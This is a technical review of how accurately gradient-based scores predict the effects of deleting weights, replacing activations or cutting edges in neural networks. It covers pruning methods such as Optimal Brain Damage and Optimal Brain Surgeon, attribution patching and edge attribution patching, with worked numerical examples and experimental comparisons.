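If different replacements define different effects, a gradient score built for one of them should predict the others poorly. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this on flyvis, a network that models motion vision in the fruit fly. Its wiring follows the anatomy of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types and 1.5 million connections. All connections from one cell type to another share a single trainable scale factor, so there are only 604 classes of connection. Dhawan could therefore remove every class in turn and measure the effect, which would reveal any false negatives in the gradient scores.

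The network takes moving stripes as input, and a decoder reads out the motion the network detects. Dhawan's two metrics were the decoded motion in the true direction and, for stripes that swap dark and light at every step, the decoded motion against the nominal direction. The measured effect of a class was the fall in the metric as a share of its intact value. Ten trained versions of the network and two metrics gave 20 complete sets of 604 effects.

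Removing a class takes away the current it delivers to the receiving neurons. Dhawan replaced that current with one of three things: nothing, the class's average current on six other films with stripes moving in other directions (the *held-out mean*), or its frame-by-frame current from the film used for the other metric (the *counterfactual*). An average from the same film would have been a poor choice because it carries information about that film. When Dhawan used such averages for everything outside a small set of connections, the network seemed to work with a median of 4.5 classes. But only 3 of the 16 successful sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder, so the replacement currents were supplying the answer.

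The score for zeroing a class is its scale factor w times the gradient for w, which estimates how far the metric falls without the class's current. The matched score subtracts an estimate of what the replacement current gives back:

w · ∂M/∂w − ∇ₓM · r,

where r is the replacement current and ∇ₓM is the gradient of the metric with respect to the current entering the receiving neurons.

Dhawan compared scores with measured effects in two main ways. *Spearman rank correlation* is the correlation between the ranking of all 604 classes by score and their ranking by measured effect. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen class from the measured top 20 has a higher score than a randomly chosen class from the other 584. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The last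 column of the table shows how many of the measured top 20 were also in the top 20 by score.

| Score built for | Measured with | Rank correlation, metric 1 | Rank correlation, metric 2 | AUROC | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 10.0 |
| zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 9.7 |
| held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 13.1 |
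| zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 9.6 |
| counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 11.4 |

Averaged over the 20 cases, the rank correlation with the held-out-mean effects was 0.872 for the matched score and 0.126 for the score built for zeroing. The zeroing score predicts the effects of zeroing very well, as the first row shows, so a poor linear approximation can't be the cause of its low correlation here. Noise can't be the cause either, because Dhawan ran every intervention three times and the rankings from the repeated runs never correlated below 0.98.

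The AUROC, by contrast, falls only from 0.970 to 0.933. The AUROC and the rank correlation can differ this much because they depend on different connections. A score that ranked the correct 20 classes on top and the other 584 at random would have an AUROC of 1 but a rank correlation of only about 0.10. The zeroing score comes close to this pattern. A class that carries a strong motion signal to neurons that affect the decoder probably has a large displacement under any replacement, so it scores high either way. Lower in the ranking, the zeroing score counts steady current, which replacement with the held-out mean leaves in place.

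The mismatch also affects connections with large effects. Among classes from the measured top 100, the rank correlation was only 0.132 for the zeroing score, compared with 0.783 for the matched one. Dhawan concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention a score was built for. A rank correlation tests only the order of the effects, but a score that gets the order this wrong can't have the relative sizes right. Sign errors might also explain part of the gap. Dhawan doesn't specify whether the top 20 are the largest effects in absolute terms. If they are, a score with the wrong sign would lower the rank correlation without lowering the AUROC.

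A mismatched score also identifies the important connections only roughly. An AUROC of 0.933 means that a class from the measured top 20 has, on average, about 39 less important classes scored above it. The measured top 20s for zero, held-out mean and counterfactual also had only about five to seven classes in common. Even the matched score left 72 of the 400 top-20 entries outside its top 40, so a researcher who tested only those 40 classes would miss 18% of those entries.

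These results come from one architecture and two metrics, and the second metric was close to zero in most of the ten networks. The held-out means came from the same kinds of striped films as the test, in only three directions. The scale factors are also shared, and removing a class removes about 2,500 connections on average, so the results don't show how well a gradient would rank single connections that each had their own weight.

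## How well do gradients predict the effect of deleting a weight?

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the first-order estimate of the effect on the loss is −w times the gradient. This estimate fails in a fully trained network because gradient descent has brought the gradient of the loss, averaged over the training examples, close to zero. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero for every weight, so the estimated effect of every deletion is also zero, even for weights whose deletion would change the loss.

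Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the loss L(w) = (w − 3)². Training ends at w = 3, where the slope 2(w − 3) is 0. The estimated effect of deleting w, which means setting it to 0, is −3 × 0 = 0, but the measured effect is L(0) − L(3) = 9. The gradient correctly describes tiny changes to w, which hardly affect the loss, but deletion moves w from 3 all the way to 0.

The estimate is also poor when training stops close to the minimum. At w = 2.9 the gradient is −0.2 and the estimate is +0.58. At w = 3.1 the gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.62, which would mean that deletion improves the model. Deleting the weight actually raises the loss by 8.99 in both cases. For a positive w, the estimate is negative whenever w is above 3, but deletion lowers the loss only if w is above 6, twice its best value.

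Many training runs also penalise large weights by adding ½λw² to the loss for each weight, where λ is a small constant. At the minimum of the combined loss, the gradient of the original loss is −λw, so the estimated effect of deleting a weight is λw². Ranking weights by this estimate gives the same order as ranking them by size.

All this applies to the loss averaged over the training data. The gradient of the loss on a single prompt, or of another metric such as the difference between two logits, can be far from zero at the end of training.

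### Gating a unit

The problem first came up in *pruning*, which makes a network smaller by removing the parts that matter least. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky removed whole units. They imagined multiplying a unit's output by a gate α, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the unit is removed. Removing the unit changes E, the error on the training set, by E(α = 0) − E(α = 1). The first-order estimate of this change is −∂E/∂α at α = 1. One backward pass gives this derivative for all units.

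The gate scales all of the unit's outgoing weights together, so by the chain rule the estimate for the unit is the sum, over those weights, of −w times the gradient. If each weight's average gradient is zero, so is the estimate. With the squared error (t − o)², where t is the target and o the output, the slope with respect to o is −2(t − o), which approaches zero as the output approaches the target. Mozer and Smolensky therefore kept the squared error for training but computed their scores from the absolute error |t − o|, whose slope has the same magnitude however close the output is to the target.

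They tested both errors on a network with four binary inputs. The output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which accounts for 15 of the 16 input patterns, and another learned the exception. Over 100 training runs, the average score from the absolute error was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. The squared error reversed the order, with averages of 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The network always learned the exception last, so its remaining error was largest on that one pattern, and the gradient from that pattern outweighed the gradients from the other 15.

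Even with the absolute error, the scores were poor estimates of the size of the effect. In another task, one input was enough to determine the answer. Removing it raised the error by 5.36 on average, but the estimate was 0.46, almost 12 times too small. The estimates for the other three inputs were all within 0.03 of zero, so the scores still ranked that input first.

Gradient scores were often good enough for pruning. Mozer and Smolensky tested them on a task with seven inputs, where either of two pairs of inputs was enough to determine the answer. They removed the lowest-scoring input, retrained the network and repeated this until two inputs were left. All 100 runs ended with one of those pairs, compared with an expected 9.5% for random removal.

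### Second derivatives: Optimal Brain Damage

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the first Taylor term that can be nonzero is the quadratic one. For deleting a single weight w, this term is ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. In the example above, h = 2 and w = 3, so the predicted change in loss is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

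*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) ranked weights by this quantity, which it called *saliency*. A small weight can have a high saliency. A weight of 0.1 with h = 1,000 has a saliency of 5, while a weight of 2 with h = 1 has a saliency of only 2, so deleting the smaller weight first would remove the one with the higher saliency.

The method makes three assumptions. First, training has reached a minimum, so the linear term is zero and no second derivative is negative. Second, the loss is nearly quadratic over the distance from w to zero, so higher-order terms are negligible. Third, the effects of several deletions add up, so the Hessian's off-diagonal entries (those that link two different weights) can be ignored. The third assumption introduces no error when only one weight is deleted, because d then has only one nonzero entry and dᵀHd reduces to hw².

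Le Cun and colleagues made the calculation practical by ignoring the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. Their network had about 2,600 adjustable parameters, so the full Hessian would have had 6.5 million entries. They computed only the diagonal, using a second backward sweep that takes about as much computation as the gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network for reading handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting the least salient parameters first raised the training error much less than deleting the smallest ones first, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The actual error agreed well with the prediction, the sum of the deleted parameters' saliencies, for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the network's parameters. After that the two diverged, which they attribute to the off-diagonal terms and, as the deletions reached larger weights,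 to terms beyond the quadratic one.

This agreement supports the individual saliencies less than it appears to, because errors in the individual predictions can cancel in the sum. The first 800 parameters were also those with the lowest predicted effects, so the test gives little evidence about the predictions for important weights. For those weights, the displacement tends to be larger and the quadratic assumption is more doubtful. In the small network from the first section, adding the quadratic term barely improved the estimate for deleting w₁.

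### Adjusting the remaining weights: Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the diagonal assumption. In every problem they examined, many off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were about as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the other weights to make up for the deleted one.

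Let δw be the list of changes to all weights. Deleting weight q requires its change to be −w_q, and the method chooses the other changes so that the predicted loss increase ½δwᵀHδw is as small as possible. The solution is

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹),

with a predicted loss increase of

w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is its q-th diagonal entry. If H is diagonal, this is the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage and the other weights don't move.

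Suppose a network has three weights, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 0.8, at a minimum of the loss. The Hessian's diagonal entries are all 2, its off-diagonal entry for w₁ and w₂ is 1.6, and its other off-diagonal entries are 0. Optimal Brain Damage gives saliencies of 1, 4 and 0.64, so it deletes w₃. Optimal Brain Surgeon predicts loss increases of 0.36, 1.44 and 0.64, so it deletes w₁ and raises w₂ from 2 to 2.8, which offsets most of the effect of deleting w₁.

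Both calculations are correct for this loss. Deleting w₁ and changing nothing else raises the loss by 1, as Optimal Brain Damage predicts. The increase is 0.36 if the other weights are then adjusted to minimize the loss. Someone who wants a smaller network has good reason to prefer this second figure, but the first is the one that measures how much the existing network relies on w₁, and it doesn't depend on the off-diagonal entries.

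Hassibi and Stork tested smaller networks. They trained a network with nine weights to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and used each method to delete one weight from several trained solutions. Optimal Brain Surgeon always deleted a weight the network didn't need, and the adjusted network made no errors. Deleting the smallest weight or the one with the lowest diagonal saliency sometimes left a network that could not learn the task even with retraining. On three larger logic problems, Hassibi and Stork matched the accuracy of earlier networks while using 14, 15 and 4 weights instead of 58, 39 and 39.

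### Squared gradients in place of the Hessian

The full Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, about 9 × 10¹⁸ for a model with three billion weights. Even for small networks, Hassibi and Stork used a shortcut that needs only first derivatives. For a network with one output o and half the squared error as its loss, the second derivative with respect to a weight is the average over examples of

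(∂o/∂w)² − (t − o) × ∂²o/∂w².

If the outputs are close to their targets, t − o is small and the second term can be ignored. The average squared gradient of the output then approximates the second derivative, and products of gradients for two different weights approximate the off-diagonal entries. Hassibi and Stork argue that this approximation is also reasonable when the remaining error is large, because the term it ignores mostly reflects noise in the targets that pruning should not preserve. In later experiments by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, pruning with Optimal Brain Surgeon lowered the test error further than stopping training at the best moment did, while pruning with Optimal Brain Damage did not. They took these results to justify the approximation.

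Language models output probabilities, and their loss for an answer with probability p is −log p. The second derivative of this loss is

(p′/p)² − p″/p,

where p′ and p″ are the first and second derivatives of p with respect to the weight. The first term is the squared gradient of the loss. To average the second term over all possible answers, weight each answer by its probability p, which leaves the sum of p″. That sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average second derivative is therefore equal to the average squared gradient, a quantity called the *Fisher information*.

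This result holds whether or not the weights are at a minimum, but only if the answers occur as often as the model predicts. Using the answers recorded in the training data takes less computation, because ordinary training already computes their gradients. The average squared gradient for those answers, called the *empirical Fisher*, can be far from the second derivative if the model's probabilities are wrong.

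Suppose a model has one weight, w, which it outputs for every input, and two training examples with targets 3 − s and 3 + s. The average squared error is (w − 3)² + s². For every s, the minimum is at w = 3, the second derivative is 2, and deleting w by setting it to 0 raises the error by 9. At the minimum, the gradients for the two examples are 2s and −2s, so their size depends on s even though the effect of deleting w does not.

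| Targets | Measured effect of deletion | Average of \|w × gradient\| | ½w² × average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.29 and 3.71 | 9 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 and 4 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 and 5 | 9 | 12 | 72 |

The last column is correct in only one row. Up to a constant, the loss (t − w)² equals −log p for a normal distribution with variance ½, and the targets have this variance only in that row. When the model fits both targets perfectly, the squared gradient of the loss is zero and the original problem returns. Hassibi and Stork's version avoids this because it uses the gradient of the output. Here that gradient is always 1, and doubling it to match a loss without the factor of one half gives the correct second derivative of 2.

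### The return to first-order scores

The table also shows why a first-order score can carry information at a minimum of the loss. The gradients for individual examples cancel only when they are averaged with their signs. Taking the absolute value or square of each gradient before averaging prevents this.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, trace the move back to first-order scores to Molchanov and colleagues, who used them to prune image networks. Second derivatives had become too expensive for large networks, and weight size alone could miss small weights with large effects. The squared version of the score starts from the squared change in loss when a weight becomes zero and replaces it with

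(w × gradient)².

Squaring the product of weight and gradient for each example and then averaging gives w² times the average squared gradient. This is twice the Optimal Brain Damage saliency with the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian diagonal entry h, so the two scores rank weights identically, although one comes from a first-order argument and the other from a second-order one. The squared score is therefore better justified at a minimum of the loss than its derivation suggests, but, like the empirical Fisher, it depends on how well the model's probabilities match the data.

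Neither the absolute values nor the squares of the first-order estimates predict the change in loss. With targets 2 and 4, deleting w raises the loss by 3 on the first example and by 15 on the second, while the first-order estimates are −6 and 6. Their average absolute value, 6, measures how sensitive the loss on individual examples is to the weight, but not whether deleting the weight would raise or lower the loss.

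Liu and colleagues consider even the ordinary gradient to require too much memory for pruning models such as LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, since it has to be stored for every weight. They keep the original weights fixed, train small add-on matrices, and use the gradients of those matrices to approximate each weight's gradient.

### First and second order on the same network

*FAIR-Pruner* (Lin, Hussien and colleagues, 2025) compared first- and second-order scores on VGG16, an image-recognition network that classified 92.26% of test images correctly before pruning. The experiment removed *channels*, groups of weights that each compute one feature across the image.

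In the deepest convolutional layer, the choice of score hardly mattered. Removing the 20% of channels with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by 0.30 percentage points for first-order scores and 0.20 for second-order ones, and the gaps were smaller at 10% and 30%. The layer had so many dispensable channels that ranking by either score identified enough of them.

The results were very different when Lin and colleagues pruned all layers at once without retraining. They used a separate score to rank each layer's channels by how similarly they respond to different classes of image, and removed the channels that distinguish the classes least first. They used the Taylor score to limit how many channels they removed. In each layer, they removed as many as they could while keeping the overlap between those channels and an equal number of the most sensitive channels below a set tolerance.

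| Tolerance | Parameters removed (first / second order) | Accuracy lost, first order | Accuracy lost, second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 8.4% / 8.6% | 64.2 points | 24.9 points |
| 0.05 | 12.6% / 12.6% | 68.9 | 27.7 |
| 0.10 | 23.4% / 22.6% | 75.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.15 | 30.4% / 29.8% | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| 0.30 | 51.7% / 53.6% | 82.3 | 82.3 |

A loss of 82.3 points leaves an accuracy of 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Up to a tolerance of 0.10, the second-order score preserved far more accuracy for almost the same number of parameters. Retraining for three epochs (passes through the training data) removed most of the advantage. After retraining, the second-order version reached 87.64% accuracy against 87.60% at a tolerance of 0.10, and 86.91% against 85.16% at 0.30.

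To compute the first-order score, Lin and colleagues average the product of weights and gradients over the examples and then take the absolute value. Positive and negative contributions therefore cancel, a problem the squared version avoids. At an exact minimum, every channel would score zero, so a trained network's scores depend on whatever gradient remains when training stops. This may partly explain the large gap. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging might have worked better, but the experiment does not include such a score.

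The comparison is also indirect. In the all-layer test, the Taylor score affects only how many channels each layer loses, since the other score fixes their order. The accuracy figures therefore show which score leads to better pruning under this procedure, but they don't measure how closely either score matches the effect of deleting a single channel. Lin and colleagues cite a warning from Molchanov's group that removing units with small first-order scores can still cause a considerable loss, especially in deeper layers.

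### Deleting 1,500 weights from a language model

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, kept the sign of the first-order score. Their weight-adjusted gradient is

−w × gradient.

Datta and colleagues present the score as a measure of sensitivity to relative changes. If w becomes w(1 + ε) for a small ε, the loss changes by about −ε times the score. Deletion is the case ε = −1, so the score is the first-order estimate of how much deleting the weight changes the loss. However, ε = −1 is far outside the range of small changes that their proofs cover.

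They trained LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B further on data for coding, school maths and common-sense questions, then calculated the score for every weight in the attention and MLP layers. They set the weights with the most extreme scores to zero and tested the models on the same kinds of task. For LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the test sets. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by size alone reduced accuracy far less.

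That difference is unsurprising, since the estimated effect of a deletion depends on both the gradient and the size of the weight. It is harder to explain why deleting the lowest-scoring weights also wrecked the models. A high score predicts that deletion will raise the loss, and a low (strongly negative) score predicts that it will lower the loss, so these deletions should have improved the models. With 4,000 of these weights set to zero, Qwen3-4B responded to a programming task with empty comment strings and never wrote the function. With 8,000 set to zero, it still wrote fluent text on a maths problem but divided $20 among three children when there were four. The model solved both problems when the same number of weights were chosen by gradient alone or size alone and deleted.

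The example with L(w) = (w − 3)² suggests an explanation. At w = 3.1 the estimate was −0.62, because the weight was slightly too large and shrinking it a little would have reduced the loss. Deleting it went far past the minimum and raised the loss by 8.99. Choosing weights by an extreme product of size and gradient favours large weights, for which the omitted term ½hw² is also likely to be large. A strongly negative score may therefore identify a weight that would lower the loss if shrunk slightly but raise it if deleted.

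Consistent with this, Datta and colleagues also found that the scores in every layer averaged close to zero, with positive and negative values in balance. The sum of weight times gradient over a layer is the rate at which the loss changes as all the layer's weights grow in proportion, so a sum near zero means that training has left little to gain from rescaling the whole layer. Individual weights can still be slightly too large or too small.

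However, the collapse is limited evidence against the estimate for a single weight. Datta and colleagues set all the chosen weights to zero together, and the joint effect can differ greatly from the sum of the separate effects. Each of the 1,500 deletions might slightly lower the loss on its own, as predicted, yet the model could still fail when all of them are made at once. The first-order estimate for the joint deletion is the sum of the scores. This sum is negative for the lowest-scoring weights, so a rise in the loss would contradict the joint estimate but would not show that any particular score is wrong.

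The experiment also doesn't show how much the loss rose. The score predicts a change in loss, but Datta and colleagues measured the share of tasks with a correct final answer. When a model writes its answer token by token, one bad token can make the rest wrong, so accuracy may fall sharply after a modest rise in the loss. Accuracy can even improve while the loss rises. When Le Cun and colleagues removed a whole layer from an earlier digit network, its squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, yet it misclassified fewer test digits. A large rise in the loss is likely after some of the deletions by Datta and colleagues, because they saw the model repeat one word endlessly.

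A second-order score may not do better in practice, even though the signs of the first-order score are unreliable. In a separate experiment, Datta and colleagues stored most weights of two models with only 4 bits each and used different scores to choose which groups of weights to keep at full precision. They compared the absolute value of their first-order score with a version of the Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency that uses a separate Hessian for each layer. LLaMA3.2-3B solved an average of 35.2% of problems with the first-order score and 34.8% with the second-order one across two coding tests and two budgets. Gemma3-12B solved 53.3% and 52.4%. Both gaps are smaller than the standard errors. However, rounding a weight changes it much less than deleting it does, which favours a first-order score.

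One could test the single-weight estimate directly by deleting each of the 1,500 weights in turn, restoring it before deleting the next, and comparing each change in loss with that weight's score. This takes 1,500 evaluations of the loss on the same examples, which is feasible for a model of this size.

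## How well do gradients predict the effect of replacing an activation or cutting an edge?

Gradient estimates of the effect of deleting weights are poor because the average gradient is near zero. Estimates for activations mostly avoid this problem because researchers compute the gradient on a single prompt, usually for a difference between two logits. The change in the activation is also often small compared with the activation itself, because it is the difference between the activation's values on two similar prompts.

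### Attribution patching step by step

For the two sentences about John, Mary and the bag, Nanda's version of attribution patching has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, store all activations, and compute the metric, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run a backward pass from this metric and store its gradient with respect to every activation.
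4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply the difference by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

Suppose a head's output is two numbers, (0.2, −0.5) on the corrupted prompt and (0.7, −0.1) on the clean one. The displacement is (0.5, 0.4). If the gradient is (1.2, −0.5), the estimate is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, so putting the clean output into the corrupted run should raise the metric by about 0.4.

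Step 4 doesn't run the model and takes negligible compute however many components there are. This is why Nanda gets a 30,000-fold saving for GPT-2 XL.

The backward pass collects effects along every route to the output, so an early head's gradient includes its influence through later heads and MLPs. Activation patching includes the same routes because it recomputes everything downstream of the replaced activation. Estimates within one layer add up exactly, so the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum over token positions. Adding estimates from different layers can count the same effect twice, because part of an earlier head's effect may pass through a later one.

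### Gradients on the clean or the corrupted prompt

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt because the experiment inserts clean activations into that run. Syed and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* take it on the clean prompt to estimate the effect of inserting corrupted activations. Reversing the direction of replacement changes the measured effect as well as the estimate.

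Suppose the metric depends on two components, A and B, which both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric A × B equals 1 only if both components output 1, while A + B − A × B equals 1 if either does. Replacing A alone has these effects:

| Metric | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A × B | 0 | −1 |
| A + B − A × B | +1 | 0 |

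The gradient estimates all four effects exactly. For A × B, the gradient with respect to A is B, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean one. Multiplying these gradients by the respective displacements, +1 and −1, gives estimated effects of 0 and −1. Inserting clean activations into the corrupted run identifies components sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting corrupted activations into the clean run identifies components the behaviour needs. Comparing estimates for one direction with measured effects for the other would show large errors not caused by curvature.

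Taking the gradient on the clean prompt also restricts the choice of metric. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities move from their clean values. The divergence is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum and every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore use metrics specific to each task, such as the difference between two logits.

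### Small activations and whole states

Nanda compared gradient estimates with measured effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The estimates were good for head outputs and for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside the heads. They were also good for the outputs of whole attention layers and of every MLP layer except the first. They were bad for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream at a position.

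Gradients predict the effect of replacing a head's output better than the effect of replacing the whole residual stream state at a position, partly because the change is smaller. A head adds a small amount to the residual stream, whereas replacing the whole state changes everything that later components read from that position. Several inputs to the same computation may then change together, and a gradient can't capture their joint effect. For example, an attention head multiplies a value by an attention weight. If the value rises from 0 to 1 and the weight from 0.1 to 0.9, the product rises from 0 to 0.9. The gradient at the starting point gives an estimated rise of 0.1 × 1 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.1, because it treats each change as if the other factor stayed fixed. If only the value or only the weight changes, the estimate is exact. Replacing the head's output also avoids this error, because the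 multiplication has already happened.

The first MLP in GPT-2 small works largely as an extension of the token embeddings, the vectors that initially represent each token. There are about 50,000 possible tokens and no intermediate ones, so Nanda sees little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly along a straight line from one token's representation to another's.

Nanda also blamed normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. In a simplified example, normalisation only divides a two-entry state by its length, and the metric is the second entry of the result minus the first. The state is (1, 0) on the corrupted prompt and (0, 1) on the clean one. Replacing the corrupted state with the clean one moves the metric from −1 to 1, an effect of 2. At (1, 0), a small change to the first entry changes only the state's length, which normalisation cancels,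 so the gradient of the metric is (0, 1). The displacement between the two states is (−1, 1), so the gradient estimate is 1, half the actual effect.

The error is smaller when the two states have more in common. If both also contain a third entry of 10, the measured effect is 0.199 and the estimate is 0.198, because the entries that change now barely affect the length. Two sentences that differ in one name probably share much of their residual stream, so normalisation might cause a smaller error there than in the first calculation.

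Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested Nanda's explanation by removing the normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the changing divisor with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and trained the model further until it worked nearly as well as before. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 indirect-object prompts, replacing the residual stream before each block. The estimates were no better than in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), so the errors were slightly larger without normalisation, but not meaningfully so.

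Removing normalisation did fix a simpler estimate. *Direct logit attribution* estimates how much a head contributes directly to a token's logit, bypassing all later heads and MLPs. Only the final normalisation makes this path nonlinear. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in the control model and zero without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably limit attribution patching. But the model may have adapted during the extra training, so normalisation may still have contributed to attribution patching's error in the original.

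The accuracy of an estimate can also depend on where along a path a researcher takes the gradient. Replacing a neuron's input or its output with the value from the other prompt has the same measured effect, because the input determines the output. But the estimate from the output avoids error from the curvature of the neuron's activation function, so Kramár and colleagues use the outputs.

### From components to edges

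An attribution score for a head combines its effects on everything that reads its output. *Edge attribution patching*, the method of Syed and colleagues, separates these effects. For an edge from component u to a later component v, the score is

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of M with respect to the input of v),

with the gradient on the clean prompt. The gradient belongs to the downstream end because the residual stream adds up the outputs of earlier components. If v's input is a sum of 20 outputs, raising any one of them by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, so the metric changes at the same rate for all 20. One gradient at v therefore serves every edge that enters it. An attention head has three such inputs, for its queries, keys and values.

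Suppose u's output changes by (1, −2) between the prompts, and only two components take it as input. If the gradients at their inputs are (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.3), the edge scores are 0.3 and −0.8. Their sum, −0.5, is the score for u as a whole. An intervention on u alone could not separate the effect of an edge that raises the metric from that of one that lowers it.

According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 small has around ten thousand or more edges. Edge attribution patching scores them all with the same three passes and one quick multiplication per edge. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores.

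### Poor estimates that still recover circuits

Syed and colleagues compared this ranking with *automated circuit discovery* (ACDC), a slower search that uses real interventions. ACDC works through a model's edges, replaces each edge's value with the corrupted one, and cuts the edge if the metric hardly changes. The comparison used three tasks with known circuits: indirect object identification, completing Python documentation strings, and completing a range of years with a later year.

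Each method can return circuits of different sizes, so Syed and colleagues plotted the share of correct edges recovered against the share of incorrect edges included, and compared the areas under the curves. The gradient method had the largest area on two of the three tasks and the largest average area across all three. ACDC with KL divergence had the largest area on the remaining task.

The estimates themselves were poor. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared each edge's score with its measured effect. A straight line accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, which they took as a sign that the method makes edges look twice as important as they are.

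The slope alone doesn't support that reading. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of about one half means that the estimates and measured effects had almost the same standard deviation. The imperfect correlation is therefore enough to produce that slope, even if the estimates aren't too large in general.

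Some of the outliers were real overestimates, though. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the value on an outlying edge from clean to corrupted and recorded the metric. It changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start predicted too large a change. The outliers they examined were all edges from the model's embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that the metric behaves this way because a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input.

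A few such outliers can ruin R² without harming the circuit. Suppose three edges belong to a circuit and two don't:

| Edge | In the circuit | Measured effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | yes | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | no | 0.02 | 0.02 |

R² is 0.08, yet the three edges with the highest estimates are exactly the right ones. If the estimate for edge 3 were 0.6 instead of 3.0, R² would be 0.68 and the circuit would be the same. The order of edges within the circuit doesn't matter here, as long as they all rank above the others.

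The scores for the indirect-object task showed a similar separation, with only six edges outside the known circuit scoring beyond ±0.25. As expected, edges from the heads that copy the correct name to the output mostly had negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the metric, and edges from heads that suppress that name mostly had positive scores.

ACDC's use of real interventions gave it less of an advantage than one might expect. It tests each edge after cutting others, so its decisions depend on the order of the search and the damage from earlier cuts. Syed and colleagues also scored both methods against circuits that people had found, which they acknowledge are imperfect. A method can match those circuits well without measuring effects accurately. Real interventions still helped on the documentation task, where running ACDC on the edges that the gradient method had kept gave better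 results than the gradient method alone.

### The cost of finding the top components in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching as a way to choose which components to measure, the use for which it seems best suited. They used Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of experiments treated each neuron at each token position as a node, and another did the same for the queries, keys, values and outputs of each attention head. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token, which is less linear than a difference between logits and so probably a harder test.

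They first compared each node's rank by estimated effect with its rank by measured effect. For Pythia-12B and a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, many attention nodes with large measured effects had low estimated ranks. Most of these false negatives were keys and queries, whose effects Nanda had found easy to estimate in GPT-2 small, so the estimate's accuracy for one kind of component can differ between models and tasks.

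Kramár and colleagues then counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the K nodes with the largest measured effects. The count includes the passes used to estimate the effects and those used to intervene on nodes, starting with the largest estimated effect. With perfect estimates, finding the top ten nodes would take ten interventions. If nine of them held the first nine places by estimate and the tenth was in place 5,000, nine interventions would find nine of the nodes, but finding all ten would take 5,000. The number of passes needed for complete recovery can therefore depend almost entirely on the worst false negative.

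Attribution patching found the top nodes with less compute than any alternative in the comparison. The simplest alternative tested nodes in random order. Another replaced random subsets of nodes together and, for each node, compared the average effect of the subsets that included it with that of the subsets that didn't. Others replaced blocks of nodes and searched first within the blocks that had large effects. The subset and block methods use real interventions but assume that the effects of several replacements roughly add up.

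A modified version, which reduces false negatives from saturated attention and cancelling effects, did even better. Kramár and colleagues relaxed the requirement from finding all of the top nodes to finding 90% of them, which showed that this version missed only a small minority.

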